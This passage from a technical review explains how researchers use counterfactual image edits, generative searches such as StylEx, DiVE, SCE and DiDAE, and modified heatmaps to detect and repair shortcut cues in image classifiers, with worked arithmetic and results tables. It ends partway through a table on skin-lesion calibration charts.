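All these measurements assume that an edit changes the named attribute and nothing else. Nobody has a photograph of the same patient at the same moment with only that attribute changed, so researchers check edits indirectly. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) derive three checks from the mathematical definition of a counterfactual. T(x, a, b) denotes the editor's output when it changes image x from attributes a to attributes b.

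- **Effectiveness**: a separate classifier, the checker, should read the new attributes b from T(x, a, b).
- **Composition**: an edit that changes nothing should return the original, so T(x, a, a) = x.
- **Reversibility**: editing there and back should also return the original, so T(T(x, a, b), b, a) = x. An ideal editor is sure to pass this check only if the image and its attributes together pin down every other source of variation, such as pose or lighting, which is hard to establish for real photographs.

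An editor has to do well on all three. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program that always returns the original image is useless but gets a perfect score for composition and reversibility. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter composition check, which tests whether the result of a series of edits depends on the path taken. It also mentions comparing edits made one by one with the same edits made all at once as another possible check.

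None of the three directly shows whether an edit has altered some other attribute, so researchers also run checkers for the other attributes. Luo and colleagues edited 1,000 images along each attribute on their list and used CLIP to score all the listed attributes before and after. The edited attribute usually changed the most. But CLIP had also supplied the directions for the edits, so if it confuses two attributes, the same error could affect both the edit and the check and go unnoticed. *CASL* (2026) proposes the Editing Precision Ratio, a single number that compares the change in the target attribute's score with the changes in the others. This is convenient for comparing editors, but an investigator also needs to know which other attribute changed, because the classifier may depend heavily on it.

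In the X-ray study, after one version of the generator edited the view, the checkers detected the intended view in 99.6% of images and the original sex in 94.8%, but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of the remaining 27.4% reflects the effusion checkers' own mistakes rather than damage from the edit. But effusion status matched in 81% of images after edits of sex and 83% after edits of age, which suggests that changing the view did disturb the signs of effusion in some images. A classifier that used only those signs would then change its diagnosis too and appear to rely on the view.

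Monteiro and colleagues warn that checkers can also take shortcuts. If a checker for effusion had learned to use the view, it would count every change of view as a change in the disease. Xing and colleagues therefore trained separate effusion checkers for PA and AP images. They also scored their effusion edits with six publicly available classifiers. The success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% depending on the classifier, so it is hard to interpret a success rate without knowing which checker produced it. The six classifiers did, however, rank the editing methods in nearly the same order.

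### Edits that leak into other attributes

One kind of leak comes from the way many current generators strengthen an edit. Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, often use a setting called guidance. With guidance strength ω, the model favours images x in proportion to

p(x) · p(a | x)^ω

where a is the full list of attributes. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that the list includes the attributes that should stay as they are. Suppose the investigator wants an elderly woman to smile. The list then contains "smiling", "female" and "old", and a higher ω exaggerates all three. In one of their examples, a stronger smile edit also made the person look older and added glasses.

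Their remedy is to use separate strengths for the attributes that should change and those that should not:

p(x) · p(changed | x)^ω₁ · p(unchanged | x)^ω₂

In an experiment that edited the sex of patients in chest X-rays, ordinary guidance raised a checker's AUROC by 10.7 points on attributes that should have stayed the same, which suggests that the edit exaggerated them. With separate guidance strengths, that rise was only 0.6 points, while the AUROC for sex rose by 7.6 points. The method can protect only the attributes on the list, and it assumes that the researcher has sorted them correctly.

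A second kind of leak comes from the training data. A generator trained on few images of bicycles without cars may add a car when asked for a bicycle. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows an earlier method adding dark patches to women's chins when it makes them look old, because beards and age are correlated among the men in the training data. If a classifier relied on beards, such an edit would change its score, and the investigator would wrongly attribute the change to age. The risk is greatest when the generator and classifier learn from the same images, as in the method of Goyal and colleagues, because both can learn the same confounding. Xing and colleagues adapted their generator on 100,000 X-rays instead of the small biased sets used for the classifiers. This probably helped it separate view from effusion, but an investigator who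 has only the biased data cannot do the same.

Monteiro and colleagues recommend resampling the generator's training images so that the attributes become independent. This requires some images of every combination. If there is one green horizontal bar in a hundred, the generator has a few examples to learn from, though resampling will repeat them many times. Resampling cannot help if a combination is missing entirely, as when Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a class. Investigators can easily add a tag or change blur and brightness with ordinary software, so they don't need a generator for these cues.

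When a cue has a location, another remedy is to limit where the generator can draw. *RadEdit* (2023) reports that an editor guided only by text shifted the borders of the lungs, and that automatically predicted masks sometimes included tubes and other devices because the generator had learned to associate these devices with disease. RadEdit uses several masks, including one for regions that must not change. But a mask cannot prevent unwanted changes when the attribute affects the whole image, as the view of an X-ray does.

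### Attributes that cannot vary alone, and causes nobody recorded

The definition of the causal concept effect assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this fails when concepts exclude each other. A bald man cannot have bangs, so switching on "bangs" means switching off "bald", and the measured effect reflects both changes. Hair colours raise a similar problem, because making hair black means replacing another colour. For concepts with more than two values, Goyal and colleagues therefore measure the effect relative to a chosen starting value. Any report of "the effect of black hair" should state which colour was replaced.

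Confounders that nobody recorded are harder to detect. Suppose a hospital takes most of its AP X-rays with portable machines that produce slightly hazier images. If the data contain no label for the machine, the generator will learn to associate AP views with haze, and each edit of the view will change the haze too. A classifier that relied on haze would then appear to rely on the view. The checks described above would miss this because nobody would have thought to build a checker for haze.

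These methods assume that no such confounder exists. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is probably false for real data and cannot be tested with images and labels alone. Monteiro and colleagues explain that even when the assumption holds, different generators can fit the same data equally well but produce different versions of the same edit. Repeating the audit with a second generator, trained on data from another hospital, would expose some of these errors, but not those common to both hospitals.

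All of these methods also require the investigator to name the attribute. Typing a new phrase into ZOOM takes seconds, whereas labelling thousands of photographs takes weeks, so she can test many more candidates. But Luo and colleagues say that users still need to know the field well enough to choose relevant ones. If "bangs" were missing from the list for their age classifier, another attribute would rank highest, perhaps one whose edit happens to shorten the hair over the forehead. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent to do the testing. The agent can generate images from text, edit one aspect of them by written instruction and compare the classifier's scores. It can work through candidates faster than a person, but it too has to put a cue into words before testing it.

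## Searching for a cue nobody has named

An investigator who cannot name a cue can still have a computer search for it. The search starts from one of her images and looks for a similar image that the classifier puts in another class, called a generative counterfactual. Unlike in an edit of a named attribute, the search determines what changes. If it replaces the rocks behind a lizard with grass and the classifier's label changes to "crocodile", she has found a cue that nobody had named.

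### What the search rewards

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, write the usual objective for an original image x and a candidate x̃ as

L(x̃) = f(x̃) + λ · s(x, x̃)

Here f is the score for the original class, s measures how different the two images look, and λ sets the balance between f and s. The search tries to minimize L, which favors candidates that change the decision and stay close to the original. Most methods also require the candidate to be realistic, usually by considering only images that a generative model can produce.

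Without that requirement, the search tends to return noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of them, and every weight is 0.001 or −0.001. Shifting each value by 0.01 of its range, in whichever direction lowers the score, reduces the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5. That may well flip the decision, but nobody could see the difference. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they have a similar weakness, and researchers call images altered this way adversarial examples. These images change the decision without revealing any property that a person would recognise.

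A generative model filters out most, but not all, of this noise. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier's score also has small local irregularities among realistic images. A search that stops at the nearest image that flips the prediction may have found one of these irregularities rather than a feature the classifier generally uses.

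The measure of closeness can also favour edits to small regions. Many methods add up the changes to all the pixels and penalise the total, which keeps edits small and easy to read. Suppose a 64 by 64 image shows an 8 by 8 square on a plain background. Changing the brightness of the square by 0.5 gives a penalty of 64 × 0.5 = 32. The same change to the background gives 4,032 × 0.5 = 2,016, which is 63 times as much. Even if the classifier relies mainly on the background, the search may alter the square because the penalty is smaller, and the investigator would conclude that the classifier uses the right feature.

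### Early searches

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which trains a new generator for each classifier. The generator learns to rebuild photographs so that the classifier gives each copy the same output as the original, and it must therefore reproduce the details that affect the decision. The generator is a version of StyleGAN, which controls an image through many numbers called style coordinates. Many of these numbers each affect a single visible property, such as whether a cat's mouth is open.

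StylEx then changes the coordinates one at a time and keeps the one with the largest average effect on the classifier's output. It sets aside the images for which this coordinate changes the output substantially, and repeats the search on the rest.

For a classifier that detects an eye disease in retinal photographs, changing up to ten StylEx coordinates flipped the decision on every image. The same test with an ordinarily trained generator flipped none, because that generator produced only healthy retinas. For a classifier of perceived age, the two generators performed about equally well, flipping 94% and 93% of decisions. An ordinary generator may be good enough for large facial features but useless for fine signs of disease. None of these classifiers had a planted cue, so the results show that the edits influence decisions, but not whether StylEx found every cue the classifiers rely on.

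Another limitation is that a search on a smile classifier usually adds or removes a smile. This is correct, but the investigator learns little from it. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) introduces DiVE, which looks for several changes to an image's latent at once and penalises changes that point in similar directions. One variant also groups the latent's dimensions by how they affect the classifier and reserves a different group for each counterfactual, so that the smile cannot be the main change in every one.

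One test of DiVE used a smile classifier with a planted gender bias, trained on photographs in which only the men smiled. A separate network then measured how often a counterfactual changed the person's gender.

| Classifier and target of the search | Counterfactuals that changed gender | Bias measured in the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, towards "smiling" | 22% | 75% |
| Biased, towards "not smiling" | 36% | 67% |
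| Unbiased, towards "smiling" | 10% | 4% |
| Unbiased, towards "not smiling" | 7% | 0% |

The counterfactuals distinguish the biased classifier from the unbiased one, but they show only about a third to a half of its bias. The search can also flip the decision by altering the mouth, and then no other change is needed. An investigator who saw gender change in 22% of the images might mistake gender for a minor factor.

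Cohen and colleagues look for cues by running other classifiers on the counterfactuals, a method they call counterfactual alignment. The search moves the image's latent z against the gradient of the classifier's output, where D is the decoder:

z′ = z − λ · ∂f(D(z)) / ∂z

It increases λ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. The relative change for a second classifier is the change in its output divided by the change in the first classifier's output. A value near 1 means the two outputs move together, and a value near −1 means they move in opposite directions. The finding that "big nose" rises as "pointy nose" falls is based on this measure.

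To check the method, they built a biased classifier by adding 0.3 times the score for arched eyebrows to the score for smiling. On the one face they show, the relative change for eyebrows was 0.01 with the original smile classifier and 0.97 with the biased one, so the method clearly detected the planted cue. But 0.97 does not measure how much the biased classifier relies on eyebrows. It measures how much the edit changed the eyebrow score, which can be a lot even if that score has a small weight in the biased classifier. Here the eyebrows contributed only 0.3 × 0.97 = 29% of the fall in the biased score, and the smile contributed the rest.

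They also studied classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, trained on pictures that mostly show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. The relative change for a water-background classifier was 0.35 with an ordinary bird classifier and 0.25 with one trained to resist the background cue. On test images with misleading backgrounds, the ordinary bird classifier had an AUROC of 0.69 and the resistant one 0.92. The relative change therefore ranks the two correctly but makes the improvement look modest, possibly because the background classifier learned from the same pictures and may itself respond to birds. Cohen and colleagues warn that two classifiers can appear aligned because they share a cue that neither is named after.

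Alignment saves the investigator from inspecting thousands of images, but the choice of other classifiers limits the search much as a list of concepts would. Alignment can reveal a cue only if one of those classifiers responds to it.

Sobieski and Biecek look for a direction that works on every image. They make random changes to the latent of a single image and record the classifier's output and the visible difference each time. They fit a small network to these records and use its gradient as the direction. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals, and they report that one direction can flip decisions across a whole dataset.

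But a single direction tends to mix cues. Suppose a classifier's score is 3b + 4s, where b is the brightness of the background and s is the brightness of the square, and an image scores 5. The shortest way to bring the score to 0 is to lower b by 0.6 and s by 0.8, a distance of 1. Lowering only b would take a change of 1.67, and lowering only s would take 1.25. A search that favors small changes will therefore change both, and the investigator cannot tell from the picture whether changing only one would have been enough. Sobieski and Biecek get some variety by computing further directions, at right angles to one another, from the curvature of the small network.

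### SCE: a smoother classifier and a lock on earlier edits

The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to avoid both local quirks and repeated answers. It works as follows:

1. Train a second network to imitate the classifier on blended and slightly perturbed images. The score of this surrogate varies more smoothly, so its gradient follows broad trends.
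2. Change the image a little in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. A diffusion model filters the change to keep the image realistic.
3. Undo any part of the change that an earlier counterfactual for the same image already made. This is the lock.
4. Restore the original pixels in some regions, so that the edit stays sparse. A penalty on pixel changes has the same purpose.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the real classifier changes its decision, then start on the next counterfactual.

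If a classifier relies on a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the lock makes the second counterfactual change the hat or the background.

### Repairing the classifier as a test

A counterfactual that reveals a shortcut should also help remove it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation. A teacher, either a person or another model, compares each counterfactual with its original. If the edit flipped the classifier's decision without changing the feature that defines the class, the method adds the counterfactual to the training set with the original's label. Retraining on these images teaches the classifier to ignore whatever the edit changed.

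The gain is the share of errors that the repair removes, measured on test images in which the cue no longer predicts the class:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 51.1% to 94.5%, the gain is 43.4 of a possible 48.9 points, or about 89%. As a control, the team used a teacher that gave random verdicts, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The improvement therefore depends on the teacher's judgement, not simply on having more images.

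One study compared four search methods on three planted cues. In the synthetic Square dataset, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the planted cue is the brightness of the background. In the face dataset, the class is "smiling" and the cue is a copyright tag in the corner. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, the class is "tumour" and the cue is the hospital, which shows in the stain. Three of the four methods, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, are earlier searches that use diffusion models.

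| Planted cue | Accuracy before repair | After repair with ACE | With DiME | With FastDiME | With SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, background brightness | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Faces, copyright tag | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17, hospital | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

ACE did as well as SCE on the small tag but achieved nothing on the two global cues. This looks like the bias against large cues that the arithmetic predicts, since ACE penalises pixel changes and restores original pixels at the end. But the pattern is not consistent across methods. FastDiME has the same two features and repaired the Square classifier well, whereas DiME, which Bender and colleagues list as having neither, did not repair it at all.

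Removing the pixel penalty and the restoring step made SCE less likely to change the background on Square. The measure is how often the counterfactuals change the classifier's dominant feature, divided by how often that feature dominates its decisions. It fell from 104% to 26%, and the gain fell from 93.4 to 68.7. The edits also became much less sparse. Perhaps the search then changed square and background together, whereas restoring pixels at every step had limited it to one of them. A pixel penalty thus discourages changes to a global cue, but a search can still find the cue if the classifier responds to it strongly, and a preference for sparse edits may even help to isolate it.

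Without the smooth surrogate, SCE flipped only 2% of decisions. Without the diffusion model, the gain was 32.8, and most of the flips did not carry over to a second network, as one would expect of adversarial noise. Without the lock, the gain was still 89.9, although the two counterfactuals for each image became nearly identical. Square has only one shortcut, so a second counterfactual adds little there.

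The repair study also includes a cue that nobody planted. A classifier had to sort follicles in images of rat ovaries into "primordial" and "growing". Biologists distinguish them by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The first counterfactuals changed the follicle's size. After the repair, the counterfactuals changed the cells instead. Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of size and class rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. Size is a property of the whole follicle, so the search worked on a natural global cue. However, the team had already noticed the link with size in a preliminary analysis, so the search only confirmed it.

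### DiDAE: one dictionary direction at a time

SCE is slow because every counterfactual requires many passes through a diffusion model. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE), which replaces the search with a single calculated step.

It needs an encoder such as CLIP, which turns an image into a representation z, and a diffusion model that can turn an edited representation back into an image. It also needs a dictionary, a set of directions v₁, v₂ and so on in the encoder's space, each meant to stand for one concept. The coefficient c_k measures how strongly direction k is present in an image. To edit the image along direction k, DiDAE moves the coefficient to a new value c′_k and leaves the rest of the representation alone:

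z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) · v_k

The new value is always the coefficient's largest or smallest value in a set of validation images. This limits the step size without adding a setting to tune. Fixed step sizes changed some images too little and made others unrealistic. The limit applies only to the coefficient being changed, so the resulting combination of coefficients can still be one that never occurs in the data.

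To choose between the largest and smallest value, DiDAE uses a linear approximation of the classifier, P(z) = w · z + b. The approximation also predicts whether the edit will flip the decision, which it should if

|c′_k − c_k| ≥ |P(z) / (w · v_k)|

In the example with the score 3b + 4s = 5, flipping the decision by changing one coefficient requires a fall of 1.67 for the background or 1.25 for the square. If the limit based on the validation images is a fall of 1.5 for each coefficient, only changing the square can flip the decision on its own.

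When DiDAE ranks directions by their influence on a classifier, it runs the real classifier on the finished image to check whether the decision flipped. It also encodes the image again to check whether the intended coefficient moved as requested. An edit that passes both checks counts as a verified flip.

The team compared gains on Square, Camelyon17 and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which they made blond hair correlate with gender. The ± figures are standard deviations over four runs, and entries without one come from a single run. DAE refers to methods that use one direction per classifier.

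| Method | Square | CelebA | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5.0 ± 13.8 | 12.5 ± 22.2 |
| DiME | 69.1 ± 3.5 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 ± 7.4 | 13.1 ± 3.2 | 15.3 ± 3.1 |
| SCE | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 ± 2.2 | 35.5 ± 2.3 | 35.0 ± 10.0 |

DiDAE produced about 48 counterfactuals per second on Square, compared with 0.02 for SCE. DAE did not flip any decisions on Square. DiDAE had the highest gain on CelebA and Camelyon17, but its lead over SCE's single run on Camelyon17 was not much larger than the variation between DiDAE's runs.

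These comparisons are not very firm, because some of the gains differ widely between papers. DiME's gain on Square is 69.1 here but was 9.3 in the SCE paper, and FastDiME's is 66.3 here but was −3.3 there. SCE's gain was nearly the same in both, at 90.6 and 93.4. Sidney Bender is the first author of the papers on SCE, the repair method and DiDAE, so the differences arose within one research group, and none of the three papers is an independent test of the others.

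A larger reservation is that, in both tests, the team fitted DiDAE's dictionary to labels that included the planted cue. On CelebA, the labels were blond hair and gender, and these were the only two directions DiDAE could edit. On Square, they were four known properties, including the brightness of the background. A dictionary fitted without labels did almost as well on Square, with a gain of 78.2 compared with 79.2 in the same run, but the encoder had already learned to predict the four properties. These tests show how well DiDAE can draw and repair a cue it has been given, but not whether it can find one.

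Camelyon17 is the fairer test. On this dataset, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rebuild each representation from a few active directions. Of the 1,024 directions, DiDAE edited the two with the largest weights in the linear approximation.

### Whether SCE needs cues in separate places

In the DiDAE paper, Bender and colleagues state that SCE's mechanisms for sparse and diverse edits work only when features occupy different parts of the image, and fail when, for example, one feature is global. Yet SCE achieved its best result on Square, where the planted cue is background brightness.

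The two are compatible, because a cue can cover a large area without overlapping the feature that defines the class. In Square, every pixel belongs to either the square or the background, so SCE can restore the original pixels of one and leave the other changed. It cannot do this with a stain, because the stain colours the same cells whose shape indicates a tumour.

The results on Camelyon17 partly support this explanation. In the DiDAE paper, SCE's two counterfactuals for the same tissue image changed tumour and stain in the same proportions, which gave a diversity score of 0. In the SCE paper, the score on Camelyon17 was higher but still low, at 33.6 out of 100. That paper also used SCE to reveal two strategies in a blond-hair classifier, one based on hair colour and one on male and female features. The mechanisms therefore don't seem to fail every time cues overlap.

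A modified version of Square would test this directly. The class would depend on the contrast between the square and its surroundings, and the planted cue would be the brightness of the whole picture, including the square. If SCE's gain then fell sharply and DiDAE's did not, overlap would be the likely reason.

### Ranking thousands of directions

DiDAE comes closest to finding an unnamed cue when it ranks a large dictionary built by someone else. For photographs, Bender and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for CLIP. A regression that favours few non-zero weights first selects the directions that best predict the classifier's output. DiDAE then edits the images along each selected direction and ranks these directions by their verified flips.

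In one test, they deliberately made a water jet a cue for distinguishing fireboats from lifeboats by training a classifier only on photographs of fireboats with a jet and lifeboats without one. The jet ranked first. The linear approximation predicted 444 flips for it, of which 109 happened on the finished images and 92 passed both checks. Without the checks, a direction that an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire" would have ranked second, with 309 predicted flips, but only 4 were verified.

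After the repair, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one, as expected if the classifier had relied on the jet. But the team had used the dictionary's own water-jet direction to select the training photographs, so the dictionary was certain to contain the planted cue. The test shows that the ranking can pick the right direction out of thousands, but not that a dictionary will contain whatever cue a classifier has learned.

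Another classifier had learned to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no planted cue. Only four directions had verified flips. The top one was named "bin", but the edits changed the body of the car, so the team counted it as legitimate. Railway tracks came second with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. An earlier study had reported graffiti as a spurious feature of freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding.

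The pictures also showed that "tracks" was an inaccurate name for the direction, which represents a central view down a receding track, often with no railway car in sight. The classifier labelled such views as freight cars. This makes the finding harder to interpret. If an edit removes a passenger car, the decision may change because the car is gone, not because of the tracks, since the classifier must choose one of its two classes even for an empty track.

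The repair doesn't settle whether the classifier relied on tracks, because its accuracy was already high. Average accuracy over the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. Among test images with tracks, the original classifier had misclassified one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. A stronger test would be to add tracks under a passenger car with ordinary image-editing software, leaving the car unchanged, and check whether the classifier's score changes.

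### How a search can mislead

**Entangled edits.** The re-encoding check tests whether the intended coefficient moved, but not whether everything else stayed the same. If a direction combines a cue with a legitimate feature, its edits can pass both checks, and the investigator may attribute the effect to the wrong one. Dictionaries learned without labels are especially prone to this. On Square, two of the directions found without labels mixed horizontal and vertical position, because the method selects directions for high variance, regardless of whether people can name them.

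The search can miss a cue that the generator cannot draw. The retinal photographs are the clearest example, since an ordinary generator produced no diseased retinas and therefore no counterfactuals. Cohen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with the waterbirds, because their general-purpose autoencoder had difficulty altering details of birds. The compression traces that revealed the file format of product photographs would probably be even harder, because the descriptions that CLIP learned from seldom mention compression and a decoder may not reproduce such traces faithfully. In such cases, the search may return a weaker cue that the generator can draw, with no sign that it missed a stronger one.

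**One counterfactual hiding others.** DiVE's results show that a search that finds one change sufficient to flip the decision can understate the importance of another feature. A feature can also be understated when changing it alone isn't sufficient. The CelebA classifier relied about equally on hair colour and gender, so changing one left the other supporting the original class. The decision then flipped only about half the time, and in one run 53% of DiDAE's attempts succeeded. A classifier may therefore use a feature even if changing it doesn't flip the decision, so the investigator should record how far the score moved as well as whether the decision changed.

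**Misleading quality measures.** Researchers often check for adversarial noise by training a second network to imitate the classifier and counting how many edits that flip the classifier's prediction also flip the second network's. They also use a trusted network, the "oracle", to score how sparse and diverse the edits are. Bender and colleagues point out that some adversarial patterns fool every network trained on the same data. A pattern that also fools the oracle would score well on all these measures without changing anything meaningful in the image.

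They suspect that something similar inflated SCE's scores on CelebA, where 96.5% of SCE's flips carried over to the second network, compared with 82.7% of DiDAE's. In randomly chosen examples, SCE had often added masks and odd textures to the faces. The team making this judgement has a competing method, and they acknowledge that a blinded study with human judges has yet to be done. The measures also favour DiDAE in one respect, because the CelebA oracle was trained on the same labels used for DiDAE's dictionary.

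They put most weight on the gain, since a classifier should learn nothing useful from adversarial noise. The gain is therefore good for comparing methods on planted cues. It is hard to use when the cue is unknown, because measuring it requires test images in which the cue no longer predicts the class, and the investigator cannot assemble those without knowing the cue. Bender and colleagues suggest using feedback accuracy in this situation, the share of counterfactuals on validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. It needs no special test set, but it can reveal only shortcuts that the search finds and the teacher recognises.

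### Deciding which change is spurious

A counterfactual can show that darkening the background changes the classifier's decision, but a person or another model has to judge whether using the background is wrong. In most of the planted tests, this judgment came from a teacher model trained on data without the planted link. Such a model is easy to get when the researchers created the link themselves, but an investigator looking for an unknown cue usually doesn't have one. For the boats and railway cars in the DiDAE paper, the first author made the judgments.

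DiDAE reduces the work by having a person judge each direction once, from a set of before-and-after pairs, instead of judging every image. On Square, the gain was 80.1 with this method and 79.2 when a person judged every image. On CelebA, it was lower, at 20.9 compared with 32.7. The CelebA directions were less cleanly separated, so judging a whole direction at once meant keeping some images that should have been left out or discarding some that would have helped.

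The judgement can also require expert knowledge. Anyone can see that a copyright tag has nothing to do with smiling, but a teacher who did not know how biologists classify follicles could compare a small follicle with an enlarged copy, accept the change of size as a real change of class, and leave the shortcut in place.

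## Testing for reliance on something absent

Some photographs of skin lesions in the ISIC archive, a public collection, include a coloured calibration chart. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports charts in 46% of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. A classifier trained on these images could treat the chart as a sign that a lesion is benign, and could also treat its absence as a sign of malignancy. An investigator who studies the malignant images will see no chart, even if the classifier relies on its absence.

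### How a unit comes to respond to an absence

Hesse and colleagues define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if inserting the concept into the image lowers the unit's activation. The unit may be inside the network or may be a class logit.

Such a unit needs only a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept and a source of positive activation. The negative weight lowers the activation when the concept appears, and the positive source keeps the unit active when the concept is missing. That source can be another feature in the image, an average over the previous layer, or a bias, which is a constant the network adds regardless of the image.

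Hesse and colleagues trained a very small network to tell whether a picture contains a green pixel. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels and black except for 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or purple. Half of the pictures also have one green pixel. The network has two hidden units, one for red and blue and one for green. The logit for "no green" has a positive weight from the first and a negative weight from the second. With made-up weights, and counting every non-green coloured pixel equally, it works like this:

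score for "no green" = 0.1 × (red, blue and purple pixels) − 2 × (green pixels)

A picture with ten red pixels scores 1.0, and adding a green pixel lowers the score to −1.0. The red pixels carry no information about the class, but this network has no bias, so the score can be positive only when they are present. In the real network, the logit averaged 0.22 on pictures without green and −0.11 after the researchers inserted a green pixel.

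### Drawing the heatmap on the wrong class

An ordinary heatmap for "no green", drawn on a picture of that class, gives each of the ten red pixels 0.1 and the black pixels nothing. These values correctly show where the score of 1.0 came from. But an investigator would conclude from them that the network recognises the class by its red pixels, because the heatmap cannot mark the green pixel whose absence matters.

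Hesse and colleagues propose two changes. The first, non-target attribution, is to compute a class's map on images of other classes. On a picture that contains green, the map for "no green" still gives each red pixel 0.1, but it gives the green pixel −2. The second is to use feature visualisation to find the inputs that activate a unit least, instead of those that activate it most. They measure the activation before the network replaces negative values with zero, because after that step a strongly suppressed unit looks the same as an inactive one.

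A modified heatmap can therefore reveal reliance on some absences, if the investigator keeps the sign of the heatmap's values and includes images that contain the missing concept. The concept also needs a location in those images. If a classifier recognised a class by its lack of blur, the map for that class on a blurred photograph would probably be negative all over, and as hard to read as any other heatmap of a global cue.

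The amount of computation is another limit. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so drawing a map for every class on every image takes 1,000 times as many maps as drawing one per image. Hesse and colleagues tried to reduce this number by finding the ten image patches that activate a unit least and drawing maps only for the images they came from. The negative values in these maps averaged 178, compared with 112 for randomly chosen images. Because the average for random images is also high, a negative region on its own is weak evidence of an encoded absence. Some of the negative values in random images may be noise, and some may come from images that happen to contain something that suppresses the unit.

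### Absences in networks trained on photographs

To see whether ordinary networks encode absences, Hesse and colleagues tested three trained on ImageNet: the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each unit in the last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a 48 by 48 patch into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. The table gives averages over all units.

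| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch that activates the unit least | Patch that activates the unit most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

A patch of this size covers about 5% of a standard 224 by 224 image. Hiding that much of the picture would by itself lower VGG19's average to roughly 2.84. The least activating patches lowered it to 0.94, which means that their content suppresses the units. The transformer's figures are not directly comparable, because the team recorded the lowest activation at any position in the image instead of the average. Its activation also fell only slightly further with these patches than with a random patch.

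The same test distinguishes concepts that suppress a unit from concepts that are merely absent when the unit is active. For example, a unit for boats may never be active on a kitchen, even if kitchens don't lower its activation. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas describes units with logical formulas that may include NOT, based on which labelled regions a unit's active areas do not overlap. In VGG19, patches containing the concept after the NOT lowered the average only to 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same units.

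The effect was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. These counts are less striking than they seem, because the researchers chose the patches that activated each unit least and set no minimum size for the drop. Under this definition, nearly any unit should encode the absence of something. In the green-pixel network, even the logit for "green" encodes the absence of the other colours, which are irrelevant to the task.

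To test whether these absences affect decisions, Hesse and colleagues took each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the unit that contributed most to the prediction, and pasted that unit's eight least activating patches near the border. This changed 84% of predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. But a pasted patch can also add evidence for another class. For example, a piece of a German shepherd might change "collie" to "shepherd" by adding shepherd features. When the team prevented every unit from rising above its original value, so that the patches could only suppress activation, the patches changed 8.2% of predictions, compared with 3.5% for random ones. Suppression does affect decisions, then, but most of the 84% seems to come from added evidence. The team considers the figure conservative because they targeted only one unit per image.

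In the units the researchers examined more closely, the absent concepts often came from similar classes. One unit important for Border collies, for example, responded negatively to features of Leonbergers, another breed. The researchers hand-picked three of each unit's eight patches to form a coherent group, and the full sets were more mixed. Still, the pattern suggests that an investigator scoring concepts for one breed should include the distinctive features of the breeds most easily confused with it.

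### The calibration chart as a planted cue

For a clearer test on photographs, Hesse and colleagues planted an imitation of the ISIC charts on every benign training image and on no malignant one. They then tried to stop the classifier from using it. A common approach is to add a penalty to the training objective for any importance that the heatmap assigns to the chart:

loss = classification error + λ · (average size of the heatmap's values inside the chart)

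Researchers normally compute this heatmap for the correct class. Since charts appear only on benign images here, the penalty stops the chart from raising the benign logit but not from lowering the malignant one. The team therefore also applies the penalty to the heatmap for the other class. The table shows accuracy on test images, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Malignant, no chart | Malignant, chart added | Benign, no chart |
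|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Penalty on the benign map only | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
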